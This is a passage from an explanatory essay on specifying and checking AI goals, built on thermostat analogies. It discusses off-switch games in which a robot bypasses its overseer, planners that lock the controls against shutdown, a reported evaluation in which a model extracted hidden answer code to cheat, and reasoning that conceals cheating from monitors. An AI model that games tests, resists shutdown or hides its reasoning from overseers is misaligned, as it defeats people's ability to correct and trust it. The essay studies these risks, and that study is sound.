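The part that turns messages into evidence is probably the hardest to build. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest learning it from past tasks with known outcomes, which is feasible for code that has tests but much harder for a policy question whose answer nobody will know for years.

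The prior also causes trouble when it leaves out the real cause. In another of their examples, the orchestrator has to decide whether a memory leak, a timing fault or a change in an outside service caused a computer system to fail. If the real cause was an expired certificate, the three probabilities would still add up to 1, and ruling out two causes would make the third look certain. The orchestrator could add "something else" as a fourth hypothesis, but it would then have to estimate what the agents would report in that case.

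Calculating the exact value of another query also takes a lot of computation, so Papamarkou and colleagues suggest approximations such as looking one step ahead. The tiger problem shows how looking only one step ahead can fail. After one growl from the left, a second from the left would leave the best door unchanged, and one from the right would only make the two doors equally good. An agent that considers listening just once more therefore sees no benefit in it and opens a door immediately. It loses 7.5 points per round on average, whereas the best policy gains about 4.

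The abstract's claim that coherent decisions "require" Bayesian principles at this level is true only of behaviour. By Wald's theorem, a well-tested workflow that no alternative dominates acts like some Bayesian agent, even if it stores no probabilities. Papamarkou and colleagues call for benchmarks that score both success and the resources used to achieve it. These could show whether a system with an explicit belief state does better than a workflow without one, given the same resources.

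### What to look for in a task

Feedback suits tasks in which a sensor shows the error promptly, the designer knows which direction each action moves the system, and small errors do little harm. It is especially useful when disturbances are too varied to list. If the readings are late but the process is well understood, adding a small model, such as the one in a Smith predictor, may be enough.

Explicit probabilities are more useful when a single mistake can be disastrous, when gathering information takes time or resources, or when the machine's goals and trade-offs change too often to retrain it. They are worth using only if somebody can list the main possibilities and check the machine's forecasts against what happens. Otherwise, a cautious rule with a wide safety margin may well be safer than a calculated optimum. A task that needs both quick corrections and long-term plans is a good candidate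 for a planner that directs feedback loops, provided the loops can keep the machine safe while the planner is still working.

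## How goals are specified in each design

A planner can supply the set point for each feedback loop, but someone still has to specify the planner's goal. A designer can specify a machine's goal as a set point, as a reward that shapes the machine during training, or as a utility function the machine uses to compare actions. A machine may meet any of these specifications without doing what its designer wanted.

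### When the reading and the world come apart

A set point specifies a sensor reading, not the state of the world, so a candle that warmed Kennaway's thermostat by 5 degrees left the room at 15 to 16 °C instead of 20 to 21. Someone could turn the dial up by 5 degrees to compensate, but when the candle burned out, the room would warm to between 25 and 26. If the thermostat averaged its reading with one from a second sensor on the opposite wall, the candle would still raise the average by 2.5 degrees, and the room would stay between 17.5 and 18.5.

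Kennaway took a similar case from the British National Health Service, where doctors' practices had a target of keeping the waiting list for appointments to four weeks or less. A practice could meet the target by refusing to book anyone more than four weeks ahead. Suppose it sees 100 patients a week and 600 are waiting, so a new patient waits six weeks. If it limits bookings this way, the appointments book holds 400 names, and the other 200 patients have to keep ringing until a space comes up. The list is now four weeks long, but patients still wait six weeks.

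A thermostat can't light a candle, whereas the practice could change the number that its managers looked at. A machine with enough actions available can do the same. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested on the same agent software. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts:

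| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Developers who trained a model on a score that counted cheating as success would be rewarding it for cheating. The evaluation doesn't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol learned to cheat this way, and METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect how often models cheat. But the same runs gave estimates that differ by a factor of more than twenty, so a score can be a very poor substitute for the ability it is supposed to measure.

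### What a designer has to foresee

A thermostat's goal is set on a dial that remains part of the machine, so anyone can read or change it. A reward signal shapes a policy during training, and the finished machine may contain no trace of the reward rule. Changing the goal then usually requires more training.

Suppose developers reward a heating machine whenever the room is at 20 degrees, and none of the training rooms contains a candle. A policy that keeps the thermometer at 20 earns the same reward as one that keeps the room at 20, so training may produce either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. The machine behaves as intended during training and testing, but it has learned a goal that leads it to behave differently later. The paper distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which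 the stated goal allows an interpretation that nobody intended, as the waiting-list target did.

A utility function can refer to the room itself. A Bayesian agent that has seen the candle and knows its effect will infer from a reading of 20.5 that the room is at 15.5, and will turn on the heating. This works only if its model includes candles. The designer must also put a number on everything that matters, because the agent gives no weight to anything the function leaves out. Suppose the agent gets 10 points for each comfortable hour and loses 1 for each unit of fuel, but nothing for fresh air. If it can save any fuel by sealing the windows, it will seal them.

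A thermostat's set point also leaves out fresh air, but the thermostat can only work a switch. Omissions from a goal become more dangerous as the machine gets more actions and plans better. Bengio and colleagues argue that a capable planner can amplify even a small ambiguity in its safety instructions.

### Goals that can be satisfied

A thermostat does nothing once the room is warm enough, whereas an agent that wants as much money as possible can always use more. Some people therefore hope that goals like set points would be safer for powerful machines. In another exercise, Kennaway asked how a rise in hourly pay affects the hours of an employee who chooses how long to work. He answered that it depends on what the worker wants. Someone who wants £400 a week works 40 hours at £10 an hour but only 32 at £12.50. Similarly, a machine with a limited goal should need less effort as it becomes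 more capable, and should have no reason to acquire more resources than the goal requires.

A planner is never completely certain of success. Suppose a planner gets a utility of 1 if the room stays between 19 and 21 degrees all winter and 0 otherwise. With the existing heater, the probability of success is 0.95. A spare heater raises it to 0.99 and a store of fuel to 0.995. Locking the controls, so that nobody can turn the heating off, raises it to 0.999. No outcome is worth more than 1, but each step increases the expected utility, so the planner takes them all.

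*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist shutdown, because being switched off would prevent it from achieving almost any goal. The paper quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

The designer could subtract 0.01 from the utility for each extra measure. The planner would then buy the spare heater, which adds 0.04, but would not store fuel or lock the controls. However, the penalty has to reflect how bad each measure is for people, and working that out is much of the difficulty of writing a full utility function. The designer could instead tell the planner to stop looking once it finds a plan with at least a 0.98 probability of success. The planner would no longer have a reason to lock the controls, but it still could, since a plan that locks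 them also meets that threshold.

So the thermostat is safe mainly because it doesn't plan, not because its goal is limited. Even a simple loop can work against its user. A cruise control normally disengages when the driver touches the brake, but Kennaway asked readers to suppose that the switch for this had failed. Braking that would slow the car by 1 mph every second then affects the loop as the hill did, so a controller with an integral term brings the car back to 50 mph. To hold the car at 40 mph, the driver would have to overcome at least 50 per cent of extra throttle, and the integral term would add about 6 percentage points more every second until the throttle was fully open.

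A cruise control loop treats the driver's braking as a disturbance, just as it treats a hill. The set point specifies only a speed, so the designer has to add a separate switch to detect when the driver wants to slow down.

### A machine that is uncertain about its utility function

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a Bayesian way to make that distinction. Their machine is designed to maximise a person's utility function without being given the exact function, so it uses the person's behaviour as evidence of what the function is. Researchers call such arrangements assistance games. Inferring what people want from how they behave is difficult in itself.

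In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action that it believes is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait while the person, who knows the action's value, either allows it or presses the off switch. The expected values are:

- Act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
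- Switch off: 0
- Leave it to the person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore leaves the decision to the person, which gains it 4 points over acting at once. This gain is the value of the person's information, just as looking at the window was worth up to 3.2 points to the heating agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a rational person who knows the action's value. If the action might be good or bad, deferring is strictly better.

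This depends on the person's decision being related to the action's value. If somebody pressed the switch half the time regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth only 1 point and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a switch to being struck by lightning. With such a switch, bypassing the person would serve the robot's goal, just as overcoming the brake serves the cruise control's.

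The gain from deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If p is the probability that the action is good and p is at least one half, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10p, so the difference is 10(1 − p). The last column of the table is for a person who makes the wrong choice 5 per cent of the time:

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to a person who errs 5% of the time |
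|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

At 0.99, the robot still gains slightly by deferring to a perfect judge, but it would bypass one who errs 5 per cent of the time. Once it is completely certain, it gains nothing by deferring to anyone.

### Human mistakes and wrong priors

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out the value of deferring for any belief the robot may have and any pattern of human error:

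value of deferring = P(good) × P(allow | good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(allow | bad) × average loss

If gains and losses are both 10 and the person is equally likely to err whether the action is good or bad, the robot defers instead of acting only when the person's error rate is below the robot's own probability of being wrong. Not deferring can be sensible. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

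The formula is less reassuring when a supervisor makes the two kinds of error at different rates. Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that its action is good, so acting is worth 8. One supervisor stops 30 per cent of good actions but never allows a bad one. Deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3. Another allows every good action but also 30 per cent of bad ones, and deferring to him is worth 9 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 10 = 8.7. The robot would therefore defer to the careless supervisor but act without consulting the cautious one, although many people would prefer the cautious one to be in charge of a dangerous machine.

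Real errors also depend on how much is at stake. In the original game, the person allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 5, the person is wrong about 12 per cent of the time when 10 points are at stake and 45 per cent of the time when 1 point is.

Wrong priors are a more serious problem, because the robot relies on its own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose such actions are really good only 60 per cent of the time but the robot's probability is 0.99. With the 5 per cent error rate, it will act without asking and get 2 points on average instead of 5.5. Seeing the person reach for the switch may not change its mind either. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the action is good falls only to

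0.99 × 0.05 / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) = 0.84

and acting still appears to be worth 6.8 points. A robot with a probability of exactly 1 would not respond to the person at all.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain about a person's preferences strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified, which is hard to arrange because preferences are so complicated.

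They also point out that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. If the robot could learn about the person's preferences another way, it might have reason to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. The game therefore shows how uncertainty can make a machine accept correction, but not that the machine will keep accepting it as it learns.

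### Keeping the beliefs and dropping the goals

In the 2025 paper that discusses goal misgeneralization, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed "Scientist AI", a design that would avoid giving the most capable part of a system any goal. Bengio, a computer scientist, leads work on this approach at the nonprofit LawZero. The design has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct. Both would ideally be Bayesian. The system would have something like a belief state but no utility function.

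Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world and goal-directedness. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits the machine's actions to giving probabilities and aims to remove the goals. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another. For example, a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no preference between its categories, but one trained with double weight on one category does.

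Such a system could still help to control an agent. The agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability of harm, and a separate program blocks the action if the probability is above a threshold. The threshold still implies a trade-off between utilities. If a safe action is worth 5 points and harm is worth −1,000, the action breaks even at a probability of 5/1,005, or about 0.5 per cent. But people choose the threshold and can inspect it, and the predictor has no preference about the result.

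Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, acting on its answers and telling it the results. They suggest using the Scientist AI itself to block dangerous questions and answers, along with legal and other social safeguards.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), explains how to train the predictor. The first step is to separate facts from claims. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the claim that global temperatures will rise by at least 1.5 °C by 2035. The training data would record who said this and in what context, and the predictor would have to estimate from the rest of the evidence whether it is true. Separating facts from claims is meant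 to keep the predictor from repeating popular claims or imitating the goals of the people who wrote its training data.

Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers may reward the predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, but not for what happens after people use its predictions. Otherwise, training might favour predictions that make the world easier to predict.

In one of the paper's examples, which is close to a thermostat, a number moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor forecasts the probability of a step to the right, and any forecast between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes the actual probability. The predictor could therefore steer the number while remaining accurate. But left and right are mirror images in this world, and consequence-invariance requires the forecasts to be mirror images too. If the forecast at 3 is 0.7, the forecast at −3 must be 0.3.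 This rules out steering towards a set point of 5, which would require pushing right from both 3 and −3. It doesn't rule out steering towards 0, which requires pushing left from 3 and right from −3. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this exception. They also note that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, but they don't analyse this.

Their main theorem concerns predictors that are not yet accurate:

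probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that fraction by. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a thousand. In practice, nobody can compute either number directly, so most of the argument is about why they should be small.

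Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 0.01, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network uses many of the same learned features to answer different questions, so its errors may well be related. If one mistaken belief about what harms people caused all 10,000 errors, and that belief had a probability of 0.01, the probability of making them all would also be 0.01.

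Bengio and colleagues argue that if the predictor developed a hidden goal without being rewarded for having one, the goal would have to show up either in its stated explanations or as a pattern of errors that increases its training loss. They concede that the predictor might hold beliefs it can't put into words, so the argument is incomplete. The theorem also doesn't cover misuse or ordinary mistakes due to missing data, and they leave most of the empirical testing to future work.

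Other researchers treat Scientist AI as one safeguard among several. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining it with independent verification and operational controls. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a more general reason not to rely on a single checker. It proves that any program that labels every possible agent safe or unsafe must mislabel at least one. The proof constructs an agent that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

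The proof isn't specifically about Scientist AI, which estimates probabilities and can decline to answer. A checker that labelled every agent unsafe would never approve a dangerous one, but it would be useless. Developers need to know how often a real guardrail approves harmful actions and how often it blocks harmless ones, and they can only find out by testing it.

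## Checking what a machine believes and pursues

Testing shows how a machine behaved in the cases tested. For a simple feedback controller, an engineer can also prove how the error will behave in every case the equations cover. With a machine that plans or learns, people usually also want to know what it believes and what it pursues, which is harder to establish.

### Proving that a loop settles

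In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a way to prove that a system settles without solving its equations. The engineer looks for a quantity that is zero in the wanted state, positive in every other state, and always falling. For the cruise control, the square of the error will do. On a level road the error follows de/dt = −kc·e, so V = e² changes at the rate

dV/dt = 2e × de/dt = −2kc·e²

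If kc is positive, V falls whenever there is an error, so the error shrinks towards zero.

The same function V also applies to roads that nobody has described. With a disturbance d, its rate of change becomes −2kc·e² − 2e·d. Suppose kc is 0.5 per second and hills and gusts never change the speed by more than 1 mph per second. V then falls whenever the error is larger than 2 mph, so once the car is within 2 mph of the set speed, no sequence of such hills and gusts can push it outside that range.

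However, the proof applies to equations that assume the speedometer responds at once. This loop tolerates a delay of only 3.1 seconds, so if the readings arrived four seconds late, the speed would swing more and more widely. The proof would still be correct for the equations, but they would no longer describe the car. The proof also covers only the speedometer's reading, not the car's true speed. If the speedometer reads 5 per cent low, the car is doing 52.6 mph when the reading settles at 50.

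### Disturbing a variable to see what a system controls

Powers proposed a test to find what a system controls without opening it. The tester picks a variable that the system might be controlling, predicts how a disturbance would change it if nothing opposed the change, and applies the disturbance. If the variable changes much less than predicted, the tester looks for the action that opposed the change, then stops the system from sensing the variable to check that control fails.

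Take the thermostat that switches the heating on at 20 °C and off at 21 °C. The tester wants to know whether it controls the temperature of the room or the temperature at its sensor. She waits for a night that is 5 degrees colder, and later puts a candle beside the sensor:

| Disturbance | Variable | Expected without opposition | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colder night | Room | 15 to 16 °C | 20 to 21 °C |
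| Colder night | Sensor | 15 to 16 °C | 20 to 21 °C |
| Candle | Room | 20 to 21 °C | 15 to 16 °C |
| Candle | Sensor | 25 to 26 °C | 20 to 21 °C |

The cold night can't settle the matter, because it affects both variables in the same way. The candle does, because the thermostat cancels the candle's effect at the sensor and makes the room colder by doing so. The doctors' practice that refused to book anyone more than four weeks ahead would give a similar result. If another 100 patients needed appointments, the book would still hold 400 names, but the wait would rise from six weeks to seven.

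The test only compares variables that somebody has thought of. It also requires a good estimate of what would happen without opposition, since a room with thick stone walls resists a change in temperature even when the heater is broken.

A related test is to change what the system's actions do and see whether it adapts. *discovering agents*, a LessWrong discussion of a paper on this idea, quotes the paper's definition of agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when their actions begin to influence the world differently. An ordinary thermostat seems to fail, because it would keep cooling a cold room if an electrician swapped its heater for a cooler. Ashby's homeostat seems to pass, because it searched for new connections after the operator reversed one of them.

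Both tests assume the system responds to the disturbance as it would at any other time. That assumption is safe for a thermostat but less safe for a planner that can recognise a test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good goals as systems become more capable. A system with the wrong objective may still be helpful because helping serves that objective. The paper adds that current evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems is limited and often anecdotal.

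### One policy, opposite goals

Knowing everything about a system's behaviour isn't enough to determine its goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number for each action in each state, and the planner turns a reward function into a policy. An observer who knows the whole policy still has to decide which part of it is due to the goal and which part to the agent's skill.

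Suppose a machine heats the room when it is cold and switches the heater off when it is warm. Two reward functions are:

| | Cold: heater on | Cold: heater off | Warm: heater on | Warm: heater off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for comfort | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward for discomfort | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A competent planner, which always picks the action with the highest reward, produces this policy if its reward is for comfort. So does a planner that always picks the action with the lowest reward, if its reward is for discomfort. A planner that ignores rewards could produce it too. Disturbing the room won't distinguish the three machines, because they all respond to every disturbance in the same way.

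People usually resolve such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Changing the sign of both adds only a few instructions to the program, so incompetent pursuit of discomfort is about as simple an explanation as competent pursuit of comfort.

People pose a further difficulty because their real goals and biases are complicated. Any pair of planner and reward that fits a person's behaviour must contain at least enough information to reproduce that behaviour. The planner that ignores rewards needs hardly more than this. A realistic account would have to add, for instance, how far an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect a preference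 for simplicity to favour the wrong explanations, though they argue for this step informally and call it a conjecture.

Their solution is to add "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, which nobody can derive from behaviour alone. People must already share some of these, because they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Engineers also rely on one when they describe the optimal controller in the linear-quadratic problem, which picks the action with the lowest score. They call the score a cost and the controller competent, although the same behaviour would fit a controller that aims for high scores and always fails.

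The result is therefore less damaging for machines than it may seem. We can ignore the alternative to a sensible goal if the only one is the exact opposite goal, pursued with perfect incompetence. Partial incompetence is a more serious problem. If a coding agent deletes a file it should have kept, its behaviour may not show whether the deletion was a mistake or served its goal, and the two cases need different repairs.

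### Trading beliefs against utilities

Assuming competence still doesn't separate what a machine believes from what it wants. In the heater example, the agent gave an open window a probability of 0.6 after a falling reading. Compare it with an agent that gives an open window a probability of only 0.2, but has different utilities:

| | Window open | Window shut |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities of the original agent** | 0.6 | 0.4 |
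| Its utility for heater on | 8 | 2 |
| Its utility for heater off | 0 | 10 |
| **Probabilities of the other agent** | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Its utility for heater on | 24 | 1 |
| Its utility for heater off | 0 | 5 |

Both agents get an expected utility of 5.6 from heating and 4.0 from not heating. The other agent thinks an open window is less likely, but its utilities are three times as large when the window is open and half as large when it is shut. They will also make the same choice after any further evidence, because Bayes' theorem changes the odds by the same factor for both.

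An observer could offer them bets on the window. If a pound is worth the same to each agent whether the window is open or shut, the original agent will pay up to 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if the window is open, and the other agent will pay only 20p. But if the other agent also values a pound three times as much when the window is open and half as much when it is shut, it will pay up to 60p as well. Savage's theorem gives a unique probability only because it assumes that the value of a prize doesn't depend on the state of the world.

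The observer has to supply such assumptions from outside. Virgo and colleagues make a similar point about the set of good states in their theorem about regulators. This set may come from the designer's specification for a robot, or it may represent a biologist's hypothesis about how an animal evolved.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. Researchers have turned this idea into measurements. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. A "device" follows a rule from inputs to outputs, whereas an "agent" takes actions that serve a goal, with occasional errors. If both explanations start with a probability of one half, Bayes' theorem gives:

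P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agents under consideration, and D is the same average for devices.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The device explanation is that the triangle chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. The agent explanation is that it is heading for one of the balloons. If the triangle moves ten squares in a straight line to the red balloon, their formulas give an A of at least 1/44 and a D of 1/286, so the probability that it is an agent is at least 0.87. If it instead follows the walls of an empty room for three laps of 20 squares, the device explanation is more than a trillion times as probable as the explanation that it is an agent with a fixed goal, because every balloon gets nearer for half of each lap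 and further away for the other half.

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline agent, as Dennett did, because "heat if the reading is low" and "keep the temperature near the set point" are about equally simple descriptions of it. AlphaGo's policy network is easier to describe as an agent, even without any search through future moves, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights.

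The answer also depends on which devices the observer considers. If the triangle could sense the direction of the red balloon, the rule "move towards red" would explain the straight line as well as a goal does. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids, and tries a related approach in more complex environments.

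MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a probability. They imagine a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction based on the goal of getting cheese is therefore "towards the cheese, with probability 0.8". The score is the average log probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's moves, minus the figure for guessing at random:

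0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that moves at random scores zero. One that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for a policy that does worse than chance, which amounts to assuming that agents are competent.

They also tried the measure on a 4 × 10 grid in which a policy has to reach a goal without being blown over a cliff. They made the goal easier by adding squares to it, and scored the best policy for each version. One score uses the reward that the environment actually gives. The other comes from searching for whichever reward predicts the policy best:

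| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When a goal is easy, many policies achieve it, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at it. The best policies headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted their behaviour better than the actual one did. In the top row, the search should have scored at least 37.8, since the actual reward was one of the possibilities. It evidently missed the best answer, so a low score from such a search isn't good evidence that a system has no goal.

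In another experiment, a policy that moved at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4 for the actual reward, although the search found a reward for which it scored 26.1. A likely reason is that the measure assumes an imperfect agent makes fewer mistakes where they do more damage, but this policy moved at random as often beside the cliff as anywhere else.

One of their theorems could be useful for monitoring. If a machine's actions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An observer who measures the right variables can therefore find signs of a long-term goal early.

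The method's main weakness is the choice of those variables. Any policy that never acts at random gets the highest possible score with respect to its own actions, so a high score for a language model with respect to the text it writes would mean little. If a machine pursues something that nobody measured, its score may be misleadingly low. Computing the score also requires running other policies in the same environment, which is easy on a grid but may be impossible for a machine already in use at a company.

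Looking inside the machine might avoid some of these problems, but *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects to this too, because internal measures depend on how researchers interpret the internal states, just as behavioural measures depend on how they formalise goals and agents. The objection applies less to experiments in which researchers change an internal state and the behaviour changes as predicted, as the Sokoban agent's routes did. Those experiments still tested only the interpretations the researchers had thought of.

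### Reading beliefs from choices

Richens and colleagues point out that any two of an environment, a goal and a policy can help to recover the third. A planner computes a policy from an environment and a goal. Goal-inference methods infer a goal from an environment and a policy. Their own extraction method recovers the environment's transition probabilities from a goal and a policy.

The same method recovers what a robot believes if the engineer assumes that it chooses well given its own model. Suppose the sticking door opens with probability 0.7. The robot chooses between "more than k openings" and "at most k openings" in ten pushes, and it switches from the first to the second at k = 5. The engineer can infer that the robot chooses as if the door opened half the time. She can then test the door and correct the error before the robot relies on it to plan a delivery.

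This method needs only the robot's choices, so it works even if the manufacturer keeps the network's weights secret. Probing the network may find knowledge that the choices don't reveal, for example if the robot has a good model but plans badly.

The method also requires the robot to pursue the goals that the engineer gives it. A robot that was trying to fail would turn left where a competent one turns right, and vice versa. The engineer would notice that something was wrong, but couldn't tell from the robot's choices whether it had the opposite goal or was confused about its instructions. Beliefs are therefore easiest to check when the goal is known, but an engineer who suspects a hidden goal needs to know the beliefs first.

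### Proofs about an explicit model

Explicit designs try to avoid this circle by giving people the model and the goal in a readable form. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others set out a research programme of this kind, called "guaranteed safe AI". In it, a world model describes mathematically how the machine's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the machine meets the specification in that world model.

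Suppose a planner wants to save fuel by switching off an office's heater from ten in the evening until six in the morning. The specification requires that the room never fall below 5 °C, because the pipes might freeze. According to the world model, the room starts at 15 °C and loses between 0.5 and 1 degree an hour without heating, so it will be between 7 and 11 °C at six. The verifier therefore approves the plan, and it needs no information about the planner's beliefs or goals to do so.

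The usual objection is that the proof holds only if the model is accurate. If somebody leaves a window open and the room loses 2 degrees an hour, it will reach 5 degrees at three in the morning and keep cooling. The Lyapunov proof has the same limit, but a model of an office full of people can be wrong in many more ways than a model of a car's speed. The specification may also be incomplete. A minimum temperature is easy to specify, but nobody knows how to specify everything that would count as harm to a person.

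Defenders of the programme reply that the model can account for uncertainty about heat loss. If it allowed for losses of up to 2 degrees an hour, the room might be at −1 degrees by six, and the verifier would reject the plan. The designer can also monitor the model while the machine runs. Under the original model, the reading at eleven o'clock should be between 14 and 14.5 degrees. If it is 13, the model is wrong, and a separate program can hand control to an ordinary thermostat set to 8 degrees. The designer then has to prove only that the heater is strong enough to hold that temperature with a window open.

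This reply is convincing for the office, where the danger develops slowly and a simple controller can take over. It is much less convincing for an action that does irreversible harm before any reading differs from the model's predictions. Allowing for more uncertainty doesn't solve this, because a verifier that allows for every possible error will reject every useful plan.

The other obstacle is getting a good enough model. Richens and colleagues think it reasonable to expect model-free agents' abilities to grow faster than researchers' ability to model complex real environments accurately. They suggest extracting the model from the agent itself, since a more capable agent yields a more accurate model. That would help with an agent that is competent and honest. But checking the same agent's plans against this model would mean relying on evidence from the agent's own choices, so someone would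 need to test the model independently.

Up to 2026, researchers have mainly advanced separate parts of this programme. The extraction theorem now covers some agents that can't see the whole state, but Richens and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on an environment with only 20 states. Bengio's more recent work on Scientist AI keeps the world model and a limit on acceptable risk, but uses an estimated probability of harm instead of a proof. The estimate can cover questions that nobody can formalise, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that a proof would.

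### Whether written reasoning is a belief

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. If a coding agent writes that a fault is probably in the file reader, the sentence looks like an explicit belief that anyone can read without probes or bets.

Whether the agent's sentence is a belief depends on whether the rest of the machine uses it. An engineer can test this by stopping the agent, changing "file reader" to "network module" in the sentence, and letting the agent continue. If it now checks the network module first, the sentence was guiding its actions. If it still opens the file reader, its actions came from something else in the neural network, and the sentence was at most a report of it. The agent might also notice the change and correct it, which would show that the neural network held the same information elsewhere.

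A sentence can pass this test and still leave out part of the agent's reasoning. The agent may need to write down intermediate results in a long calculation but not its reason for choosing a forbidden shortcut. Training can make such omissions more common. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

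Written reasoning is therefore better evidence when it reveals a problem than when it doesn't. Suppose a model cheats on 10 of every 100 tasks, and a monitor catches it whenever its reasoning mentions the cheating. If the reasoning mentions 8 of the 10 cases, 92 tasks look clean and about 2 per cent of those involve cheating. If it mentions only 3 cases, 97 tasks look clean and about 7 per cent of those involve cheating. A developer who counted only the alarms would think the model had improved.

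The share of cheating that is visible in a model's reasoning may differ between models, so a developer has to measure it for each new model. One way is to take tasks on which the developer knows the new model cheated and count how often the cheating is visible in its reasoning.
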